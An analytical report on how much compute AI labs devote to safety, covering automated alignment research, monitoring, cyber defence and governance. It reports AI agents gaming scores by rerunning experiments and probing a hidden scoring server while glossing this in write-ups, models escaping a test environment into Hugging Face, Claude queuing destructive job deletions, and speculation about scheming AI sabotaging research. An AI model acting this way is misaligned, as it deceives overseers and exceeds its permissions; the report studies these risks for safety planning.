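Extra compute could be far more useful to safety research if AI can do the researchers' work. By Ryan Greenblatt's formula for software progress, a team that gets twice as many chips but no more researchers works only 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast. Ten times as many chips make it 2.8 times as fast. But if AI can do the researchers' work, doubling the chips doubles both the labour and the number of experiments, so progress doubles. The same logic applies wherever researchers are the scarce input, whatever the exact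 formula. The case for giving safety a much larger share of compute therefore depends heavily on how well AI can do research.

### How many AI researchers a lead could support

In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a rough estimate of the workforce. He imagined a cautious group of developers some months ahead of its rivals. The group keeps building stronger models until the next step would be too dangerous, then spends the rest of its lead on alignment research. The chips that trained its newest model are now free to run copies of that model as researchers.

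Finnveden assumed the group had trained the model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023. He estimated those chips could then generate about 20 million tokens a second, with each copy of the model generating about 50. He also assumed that 100 tokens were equivalent to one second of a human researcher's work, and that ten copies could share that work by generating ten tokens each.

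Ten copies working in this way amount to one AI researcher. They need a fifth of a second to do what takes a person a second, so the AI researcher is five times as fast. It also works 24 hours a day instead of 8, so it does 15 months of human work in a month. It uses 10 × 50 = 500 tokens a second, which means the chips can support

20,000,000 ÷ 500 = 40,000 AI researchers.

Finnveden's own answer was 15,000 researchers working for 15 months for each month of lead. The difference seems to come from a mistake. He calculated the number of researchers by dividing their total output by 15, which includes a factor of 3 for the longer working day, but he had left that factor out of the total. Including it in both places and using his unrounded figure of 23 million tokens a second gives about 46,000 researchers, three times what he reported.

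A threefold error hardly matters compared with the uncertainty in the 100-token figure, which Finnveden wrote that he had more or less made up. He also assumed that all of the group's compute would go to alignment. If safety instead got 5 percent, the starting share in Gan's model, the number of researchers would fall from 40,000 to 2,000. The next table shows how many months of human research the group would get from each month of lead, using the rounded figure of 20 million tokens a second.

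| Tokens needed for one second of human research | With all of the compute | With 5 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600,000 months | 30,000 months |
| 1,000 | 60,000 months | 3,000 months |
| 10,000 | 6,000 months | 300 months |

Even the smallest figure is 25 years of one person's work for each month of lead. So if AI could replace researchers, a 5 percent share of compute would produce a lot of research, even if Finnveden's guess was a hundred times too optimistic. The same share would produce more as training runs grew. He calculated that a group that trained a model with 1,000 times the compute, in four months instead of twelve, could run about 100 times as many copies. The group would have 3,000 times the chip capacity, but each copy would need about 32 times as much compute to run.

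Finnveden himself listed several other weak points in the estimate. If the work needs human supervisors, their number and speed could limit it. If someone steals the model, the lead is gone at once. A company that has paid for an expensive training run may not be able to wait long before selling access to the model. Moving everything from capability research to alignment would require strong support inside the organisation, and perhaps pressure from regulators.

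### Would companies put them to work on safety?

Michael Dickens (2025), in *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, doubts that companies would use their AI for this purpose. Many plans for safe superintelligence rely on what he calls alignment bootstrapping, in which AI systems of roughly human ability work out how to align more capable ones. He finds this approach in the plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in independent plans by several safety researchers.

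Dickens expects companies to divide their AI workforce as they divide their human one, with most researchers on capabilities and a small minority on safety. If it made sense to put most human-level AIs on alignment, he suggests, it would also make sense to put most human researchers on it today. Competition would give companies a reason to keep this split, because the second company would be a few months behind at most, and the leader would say it couldn't risk stopping.

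Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that the plan might not need a larger share. If a company devotes 5 percent of its resources to alignment both now and when it has human-level AI, its alignment workforce becomes far more powerful just as the problem becomes harder, so alignment might keep pace with capabilities. He thought that whether this would be enough depended on how hard alignment is compared with capability research, and that the chance of success probably keeps rising with the resources spent. He also thought that pausing capability work for even a few years at about human level, to focus on safety, would improve the situation enormously, though he considered it unlikely.

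Josh You, another participant in the discussion, noted that capability research needs more compute than safety research does. This difference could help safety even if its share of compute stays constant. Suppose AI makes research labour ten times as productive, while the chips available for experiments stay the same. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, capability research becomes about 3.5 times as fast. If safety research depends more on labour, with an exponent of 0.8 (a value chosen only for illustration), it becomes 6.3 times as fast.

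The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, agrees that alignment experiments often need much less compute than capability experiments, but he describes an exception. If ordinary pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from text) turned out to produce models that plot against their developers, researchers would have to try many different kinds of pre-training, which could quickly require a great deal of compute.

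You's point also has different implications once AI does the research, because AI runs on chips. A field that needs few chips for experiments may still need many to run the AIs doing the research.

Dickens had anticipated one defence of the companies: present models are far from dangerous, so it is reasonable to wait and switch to safety when models come close to human level. He replied that he would find this easier to believe if the companies weren't already acting recklessly. He wrote that a company that intends to put safety first when the choice becomes critical should prove it by doing so now.

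The two positions are more compatible than they look, because they address different questions. Dickens predicts what companies will do, and Anthropic's measured safety share of 6 percent of R&D compute fits that prediction quite well. Greenblatt's reply is about whether such a share could be enough. He would be wrong if alignment gets harder faster than the AIs working on it improve, or if AI turns out to be much better at capability research than at alignment research. By 2026 there was some evidence on the second possibility.

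### What AI researchers achieved in 2026

The most impressive early result came from an experiment in which a small model teaches a larger one. The small model stands in for people who will have to oversee AI systems smarter than themselves. The larger model scores 0 if it does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with the correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, and running them and their experiments cost about $18,000.

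The method that performed best on chat data scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, it produced no clear improvement. They tested only one idea at that scale, and suspect that they applied it poorly. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the same experiment, also stresses that the team had chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation, because it has a single objective score.

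In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, resistance to malicious instructions and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing training methods. They tried each method on a small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, then checked its score on several public tests. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

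Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' best score is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the team pays its human researchers $150 an hour.

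A smaller trial, in which a weaker model helped to align a stronger one, is perhaps more relevant to Greenblatt's argument. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data and raised the model's score in a simulated behavioural audit to 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. The audit covered only the ten problems that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so it does not measure alignment in general.

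These experiments used very little compute. The August project produced 1,601 methods across all its runs. Training took half an hour per method, or about 800 chip-hours in total, not counting the chips that ran the agents and the tests. If Anthropic devotes about 36,000 H100 equivalents to safety research, as estimated earlier, those chips could do 800 chip-hours of work in about 80 seconds.

Capability experiments tend to be larger. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Each run had eight H200 chips for up to eight days, so one run could use nearly twice as many chip-hours as all the training in the August alignment project. This fits You's claim that capability research needs more compute, although alignment researchers may also have chosen problems that need little compute.

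The first experiment cost about $22 per agent-hour, including the experiments the agents ran, which gives a check on Finnveden's guess. If Anthropic spent $300 million to $400 million on safety compute in the first half of 2026, that would have kept 3,000 to 4,000 such agents running day and night for those six months. The 5 percent version of his estimate has 2,000 AI researchers, so this is one and a half to two times as many. But nobody has shown that one of these agents can replace a human researcher, and on less tidy problems they clearly could not.

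### More money did not help with open questions

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI could discover a new training technique as good as one that people had recently found. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, far more than the August alignment experiments used for any one problem. Neither model had seen the human technique, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, apparently by reusing older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

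Both models also used compute to make their results look better. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, and they mentioned this only in passing or not at all in their write-ups. Owen and Bye concluded that people would have to check all of an AI's research carefully, which makes the research less valuable.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that isn't measured by a single score. They asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, and separate credit for GPU experiments. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect changes in the data given to a model.

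The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results and rejected both. They knew that an AI had written them, which may have affected their judgement, but the weaknesses were plain. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and did nearly all the engineering without help, but they gave up their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. AI reviewers kept rejecting their drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

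Both agents spent less than half of their credit. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model spent all $3,000 in just over two days and left about 100 hours unused, according to R&D World. The resulting paper had much the same faults. A larger budget would probably not have fixed any of these papers, because the agents lacked the judgement to use the resources they had.

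This evidence is thin because it covers only two research questions, and it may become outdated. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. Even the models that Kirgis and colleagues tested could help a safety team by doing the engineering, which would let people run many more experiments. Compute would then be more useful to human researchers well before AI could replace them.

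### Results that nobody can check

These successes and failures differ much as Carlsmith would expect. He sorts research by how people judge it. Some work can be judged by whether a number goes up. In ordinary science, researchers have to interpret their results, but new experiments can expose their mistakes. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can judge an answer only by thinking and arguing about it.

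Some alignment work has a measurable goal, such as reducing sycophancy on a set of tests. Some is ordinary science, such as studying how a model behaves after a certain kind of training, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that AI can do it. He is more worried about conceptual work, such as deciding whether all the evidence together justifies releasing a model. He hopes that AI researchers could first do a huge amount of experimental work on how to judge AI output, which would make it safer to automate the rest. For example, people who don't understand a subject could try to find the right answer by listening to two AIs debate it, and researchers who know the answer could measure how often they succeed.

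Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are less hopeful. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that AI systems doing safety research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them intended harm. Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people don't notice. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Their example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

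More compute could even make this problem worse. Copies of one model share the same training and are likely to share blind spots, so a thousand experiments may provide much less independent evidence than they seem to. If ten experiments each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous tendency and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5 percent chance that a shared false assumption makes all ten miss it, the overall chance of missing it is at least 5 percent, even with 10,000 experiments that rely on the same assumption.

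A safety team that wrongly declares a model safe may find out only after releasing it, when the mistake could do harm, whereas a capability researcher who misjudges a method gets a disappointing model and tries again.

People can check some of the work themselves, but not as fast as AI could produce it. In the 5 percent version of Finnveden's estimate, the AI researchers do 30,000 months of human work in a month. If a paper takes six months of human work, that is 5,000 papers. A human expert who spent a week on each paper could check about four a month, so the lab would need about 1,250 experts. Part of the safety compute would therefore have to go to AI reviewers, which again raises the question of whether to trust them.

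The question becomes harder if the AIs doing the research are scheming, which for Carlsmith means secretly working against people to gain power. They might sabotage their research or hold back good ideas. He sees three possible ways out: such scheming might not arise, human researchers might detect and prevent it, or they might get good work even from scheming systems. He considers the last frightening because it would require very reliable ways of checking results.

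The 2026 experiments offer a mild preview. Wen and colleagues kept the correct answers hidden on a separate scoring server, but their agents worked some of them out by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. In the August project, a monitor flagged 2.4 percent of the methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. These agents were gaming a score and, as far as anyone knows, were not trying to gain power. The researchers could catch them because they knew what a correct result looked like and which shortcuts they had banned.

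### Work that more machines cannot hurry

Even good, trustworthy AI researchers would need time, because more chips can run more of them at once but don't make any one line of thought much faster. Finnveden estimates that an AI researcher does 15 months of human work in a month. If part of alignment would take a person ten years because each idea builds on the one before, it would still take an AI researcher eight months. A group with a six-month lead could not finish that work in time, however many chips it had.

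Nobody knows how much of alignment research can be divided among many researchers. Testing a model's behaviour in many situations is easy to divide. Finding the right concepts for a new theory may not be, since people often have to work with a poor theory for years before they see what is wrong with it.

Experiments also add delays. Each of the August agents' trials took about half an hour, so they could run up to 96 in a row in 48 hours and learn from each one before starting the next. Chen and colleagues point out that harder problems may appear only when an AI agent has been working for days. If each trial took five days, 96 in a row would take 480 days. A lab with more chips could run them all at once, but then it couldn't use each result to choose the next experiment. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to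 get. As a possible remedy, they suggest training a model to predict which experiments are worth running.

Large numbers of AI agents can also waste effort by duplicating each other's research. When Wen and colleagues did not give their nine agents different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still beat the human score. Giving each agent a different suggestion, even a vague one such as looking inside the model or changing the weight given to some of the data, was enough to keep their ideas varied. In the August project, different starting ideas from human researchers brought no such benefit. Those agents had all read a shared survey of the literature first, which may have already given them enough ideas.

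Carlsmith worries that developers may fail simply because they don't leave enough time, collect enough examples of good alignment research, or commit enough compute, money and staff. He calls these dangers extremely serious and says he has no clever answer. He says someone has to do the work and make the time, which is why he also wants developers to hold back on capabilities.

Some of the slow work can start before automated researchers are ready. Finnveden thought much of the value of present alignment research might lie in making the problem easier to automate later. In the 2026 experiments, automated researchers made rapid progress wherever people had already built a test that was hard to cheat, so preparing for automation could mean building more of these tests. Wen and colleagues now consider designing them the main bottleneck in alignment research. Building them depends more on expert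 judgement than on compute, so a lab that raised the share of its compute going to safety might first need to hire people with that expertise.

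## Which protective and governance tasks need compute to run?

Monitoring AI agents takes compute for as long as the agents run, and if they do four times as much work next year, monitoring them will take roughly four times as much compute. It therefore makes sense to state the compute needed for research as a total amount and the compute needed for protection as a rate, such as the amount of monitoring per unit of AI use.

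Research can lower that rate. If a hypothetical lab used a quarter of its million H100 equivalents to run agents, and monitoring added 20 percent to the agents' compute, the monitors would use 50,000 H100 equivalents. Halving this overhead without weakening the monitoring would free 25,000 for as long as the agents kept running. Even a research project that used 36,000 H100 equivalents for a month, the estimated size of Anthropic's whole safety research effort, would save as much compute as it had used in about six weeks if it found a way to do this.

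### Watching AI agents

The 20 percent in this example comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), which puts the compute used by the company's new monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors. The figure varies a great deal between workloads and is not a share of all the compute OpenAI uses.

Two events prompted the change. In July, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking skill when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach.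 The company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

The new system first uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the agent's actions, its visible reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

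OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. For Astra, it also requires monitoring of all other inference that involves tool use. If the monitored work took 18 percent of a lab's compute, monitoring at OpenAI's rate would take another 3.6 percent, as much as Anthropic seems to put into safety research. If the work took 60 percent, monitoring would take 12 percent. As agents take over more of a lab's work, protection could easily use more chips than safety research does. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the overhead.

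Anthropic's public figures cover the volume of its monitoring, not the cost. In August 2026 Anthropic monitored more than one billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. According to Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's measurements, the monitors covered every agent action, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week, or about one for every 4.5 million decisions. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the busiest internal platform. Agents also hand dozens of separate tasks to sub-agents, as Wheatley notes, so the number of decisions can grow much faster than the number of people giving instructions.

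A billion checks need not be expensive. If each one reads 5,000 tokens at $1 per million tokens, a billion would cost $5 million. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense averaged about $1.5 billion a month in the first half of 2026, so the checks would take about 0.3 percent of one month's expense. If each check had to read 50,000 tokens to understand what the agent was doing, the share would be about 3 percent. Both token counts and the price are invented, but the length of the record that a monitor reads affects the cost as much as the number of decisions does.

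Without compute, protection often depends on people's attention, which runs out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that when users had to approve the programming agent's commands one at a time, they said yes to 97 percent of the requests. Now a classifier checks each action, using a small number of extra tokens. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic has stopped charging subscribers on most plans for the extra tokens. The classifier is close to the best case for protective compute because it uses little compute and saves people work.

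Labs also have to search old records when they learn of a new kind of failure. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that Anthropic searched all of those transcripts to identify four hacking evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. A lab can't budget for such a search in advance because it doesn't know what it will need to look for. The next search will also cover more transcripts.

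### Finding and fixing software flaws

Defenders of software have to spend more than attackers because they have more to search. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains how AI could make this worse. Most automated security tools used to need little computing, so a company could run them on everything it owned, but the most powerful AI models need a lot. If that continues, defenders may be unable to afford to run the best models on their whole "attack surface" (all the places where someone could try to get in), while an attacker can still afford to run them on one part of it.

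Suppose a company has 1,000 systems and a thorough search of each costs $12,500, Breunig's high estimate for one attempt at AISI's simulated network attack. Searching them all once costs $12.5 million. If the code changes enough to need a new search every quarter, the company pays $50 million a year. An attacker who searches only ten of them pays $125,000. The company must also confirm each flaw, write a repair, check that the repair breaks nothing and install it everywhere, while the attacker can stop at the first flaw that works.

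Cheaper inference would not change the ratio between the two sides, but defenders could afford much more. At $125 a search, the company's annual bill falls to $500,000, and it can cover everything. CNAS's worry therefore applies mainly to flaws that only the newest and most expensive models can find. Mythos Preview found one such flaw, 16 years old, in the video software FFmpeg. Automated testing tools had run the line of code containing it five million times without detecting it.

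Many attacks don't need the newest models. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, publicly available models solved every hacking challenge in a set, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. RAND notes that such tests don't measure how the same models help defenders.

The difference in cost between attacking and defending is easy to exaggerate. *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* compares an attack task that cost 28 cents with the roughly $35,000 a year that Microsoft charges for running one unit of its AI security assistant day and night, though it notes that the first is a solved test problem and the second is a year of available capacity. Microsoft's rate is $4 an hour, so the $85 that AISI paid for some full-length runs of its network attack would buy about 21 hours of the assistant. The hourly prices are of a similar order. The defender pays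 more because it has to cover all 8,760 hours of the year, while the attacker pays only for the hours it chooses.

How a company uses a model can matter more than how many chips it has. The same article cites a benchmark in which one model was run with three different sets of supporting software. The cost per genuine flaw found was 62 cents with one set, about 70 cents with another and $72.55 with the third. A team using the most expensive setup could cut its cost per flaw by over 99 percent by changing its software, a gain that no plausible increase in its compute budget could match.

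Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic aims to cover defenders' costs where doing so protects the most people. It committed up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview and gave access to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Once the credits run out, the model costs $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At Breunig's $12,500 a search, the full $100 million would pay for 8,000 searches, or about 160 for each organisation. That would be plenty for the maintainer of one library but probably too few for a company the size of Microsoft.

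The commitment is substantial for Anthropic but not a heavy burden. It equals about 1.1 percent of the company's compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, and a quarter to a third of what Anthropic may have spent on compute for safety research in those six months. The chips behind the credits presumably cost Anthropic less than the credits' list price. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners whose systems affect so many people gets the most protection out of each repair.

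Alongside the credits, Anthropic gave $4 million in cash to organisations that support open-source software. The 25-to-1 ratio of credits to cash looks wrong in hindsight, because a backlog of unpatched flaws followed and many of the volunteers who have to clear it need paid time more than tokens. The imbalance matters most for small projects, since large partners such as Google and Apple have their own engineers.

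Some defensive computing can replace the repeated searches. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. One set of proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such proofs used to be so laborious that the best-known example, for the seL4 operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Writing a proof takes a lot of work, but a simple program can then check it with little compute. The proof establishes that the code has the stated property, however capable an attacker's model is. But it covers only the property that someone chose to state, and someone has to repair it when programmers change the code.

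### What governments, auditors and inspectors would run

A government evaluator uses compute mostly to run the model it is testing. It gives the model dangerous tasks, such as the simulated network attack, and records how far the model gets. At $85 a run, 100 tests of that length with ten attempts each would cost $85,000 per model. An evaluator might also train the model further, to learn what a determined user could get out of it, or set it tasks that take days. Even if this additional work raised the cost a hundredfold, the total would be $8.5 million, under 0.1 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in half a year. A small public institute might struggle to pay that, but the testing would hardly change how the world's chips are divided.

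Evaluators lack access more often than they lack compute. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic's internal data when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. More compute would not have let METR publish the evidence, and probably would not have settled what it meant.

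An earlier METR review drew on even less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Still, a reviewer who depends on the company's permission is in a weaker position than an inspector with a legal right to see the records. Anthropic now plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Donated compute would do little to help evaluators who are waiting for such access.

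Auditors would need still less computing. Dean and Larsen want each company to keep a database of every workload and the chip-hours it used, and they want auditors to check the public totals against these logs. Park suggests that outsiders could verify a safety share by reclassifying a random sample of the work. To estimate a share of about 6 percent to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, an auditor needs to sample about 2,200 chip-hours, whether the lab has ten thousand chips or a million. Having an AI system read 100,000 tokens about each one would cost $5,500 at Mythos Preview's input price. Making sure that the logs are accurate and complete is harder, and takes skilled people with the right to inspect the machines.

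Inspectors enforcing a treaty would have a harder job, because a government might try to deceive them. If a treaty forbade training above a certain size, an inspector could take a copy of a declared model saved partway through training, rerun a short stretch and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. Rerunning a thousandth of a lab's work would take a thousandth of its compute, or 1,000 H100 equivalents for a lab with a million. The inspector would need to trust the chips used for this, so they could not belong to the country under inspection. That country would also have to let foreign inspectors handle some of its most valuable secrets, which would be far harder to arrange than supplying the chips.

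Governments could also use AI to make better decisions. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought, discusses tools that help people foresee events, help rival groups cooperate, or address particular dangers. A forecasting system might estimate how likely a new model is to help someone make a weapon. A negotiation system might search thousands of possible agreements for one that both sides prefer to no agreement. Policy analysts could have AI systems look for loopholes in a draft law by playing the role of companies that want to avoid it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that developers can speed up work on the most important tools, for example by directing compute towards them, instead of waiting for general progress to produce them.

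Using AI agents for forecasting and policy work could be fairly cheap. The agents in Anthropic's August alignment project cost about $4 an hour, and at that rate a government could run 1,000 of them all year for about $35 million. Their answers might not be good, though. Forecasters improve by finding out whether they were right, which can take years for the questions that matter most here. A negotiator would also have to tell the system what concessions the government would secretly accept, and few would share that with a service run by a foreign company or by a domestic one under investigation. Governments may therefore need a small number of their own secure chips.

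One governance task, reviewing a lab's research, could quickly come to need much more compute. If AI researchers inside a lab produced the 5,000 papers a month imagined earlier, a public evaluator would need AI reviewers to keep up. Suppose each paper took 40 hours to review at $22 an agent-hour, the cost of the agents in the first automated alignment experiment, including their experiments. Reviewing a single lab's papers would then cost $4.4 million a month. The evaluator's computing bill would rise with the lab's output, much as the cost of monitoring rises with the number of agents.

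### Saving the costliest safeguards for the riskiest tasks

Some safeguards are too expensive to use on every task, for example having several independent models check each step an agent takes, or using a slower model that specialists have examined thoroughly. A company could perhaps reserve them for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that risk catastrophe, such as changing the training code of a frontier model or the control software of a power grid. This would weaken the usual commercial objection to expensive safeguards, that a company that pays for them will lose customers to one that doesn't.

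The arithmetic is simple. If a fraction f of a company's compute goes to critical tasks, and the safeguards multiply the cost of those tasks by m, then the extra compute, as a share of the original total, is

f × (m − 1).

| Share of compute that goes to critical tasks | Extra compute if m = 10 | If m = 100 | If m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.9% | 100% |
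| 1% | 9% | 99% | 999% |

If 0.1 percent of a company's work were in the critical group, using a hundred times as much compute for that work would add about 10 percent to the company's total, half the overhead rate on the inference that OpenAI monitors. If 1 percent were in the group, the company would need almost twice as many chips. "Under 1 percent" is therefore too vague to determine whether a company could spare the compute for the proposal.

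A more serious problem is that the company has to find the critical tasks first. Suppose it runs a million tasks of equal size, of which 1,000 are critical, and uses a low-compute screening model that flags 95 percent of the critical tasks and 2 percent of the others. The model flags 950 critical tasks and 19,980 non-critical ones. If every flagged task gets a hundred times the usual compute, the overhead is 207 percent, compared with 10 percent if only the critical tasks got it, and nearly all of the extra compute goes to non-critical tasks. The 50 critical tasks that the model misses get no special protection.

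If a second check uses as much compute as the task itself, is as accurate as the first check, and makes its mistakes independently, about 1,300 tasks receive the full treatment. The overhead falls to about 15 percent, including the second check but not the first, which uses little compute. But the company now misses about 98 critical tasks instead of 50. OpenAI's staged monitoring follows a similar logic.

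There is also some evidence that companies misjudge where the danger is. Before August, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest, which were internal use of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning runs. It did not monitor every training run or every use of a model with tools. After the Hugging Face breach and the Astra results, it widened the coverage considerably. Dangerous actions can also occur during ordinary work. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier stopped it. A screening model that judged the session only by its opening request might well have assigned it to the group whose monitoring uses little compute.

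A company can partly avoid this problem by limiting what agents can do, which leaves it less to predict. If only one closely supervised agent can delete training jobs, and every other agent has to send it a request, then the critical tasks are the ones that reach that agent. The compute-intensive checks need to run only there. This works well for deleting data, moving money or releasing a model, where the company owns the system and can restrict access to it. It works much less well for a conversation in which someone gradually gathers the knowledge to make a weapon, because the harmful step happens outside any system the company controls. For that kind of risk, it is hard to avoid monitoring everything with checks that use little compute.

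## How large should the safety share be, and who should give up the compute?

The best-known target for safety is one third. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted this to be comparable to spending on capabilities, and noted that only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety. They did not calculate what a third would achieve. In a joint statement, published in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, Chinese and Western scientists asked developers for the same minimum and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

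Both appeals are about money, which pays for researchers as well as chips. Geoffrey Hinton applied the figure to compute when he told CBS News that companies should use "like a third" of their computing power for safety research. CBS asked the labs how much they were using, and none gave a number.

Giving safety a third of R&D compute is a very different demand from giving it a third of all compute. Suppose a lab starts with the shares in Gan's model: 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Giving safety a third of all compute would raise its share from 5 to 33.3 percent. Giving it a third of R&D compute would take less, but the amount depends on where the compute comes from. If it comes from capability research, R&D stays at 55 percent of the total, and a third of that is 18.3 percent. If it comes from customers, R&D grows, and safety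 needs 25 percent of the total to be a third of R&D (25 parts of 75).

### A quarter, by analogy with nuclear power

In a November 2026 forum post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the pseudonymous ptd (2026) wants companies to promise a quarter of their compute to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. The share would rise as models improved. ptd bases the 25 percent on nuclear power, where ptd estimates that safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs.

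ptd derives the threshold of 205 by comparing disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, and admits that this is heavily simplified. A model scoring 205 is 36 points higher, which is 7.2 doublings, or about 147 times the danger. An attack would then cause $440 billion to $880 billion of damage, a range that includes the Chernobyl figure. If danger doubled only every 10 points, the same reasoning would set the threshold at 241.

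The nuclear comparison is also loose. A containment building guards against accidents that engineers understand fairly well, whereas much safety research is meant to find out what could go wrong. OpenAI's monitoring, which adds about 20 percent to the inference it covers, is more like a plant's safety equipment than a research budget is.

ptd calls the proposal obviously insufficient, since forecasters expect AI that outperforms top human experts at about 210 points. Its attraction is that companies might accept it, and that it could prepare them for stricter rules. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, by contrast, pairs a 25 percent minimum for safety with a 70 percent minimum for customers, which leaves almost nothing for capability research.

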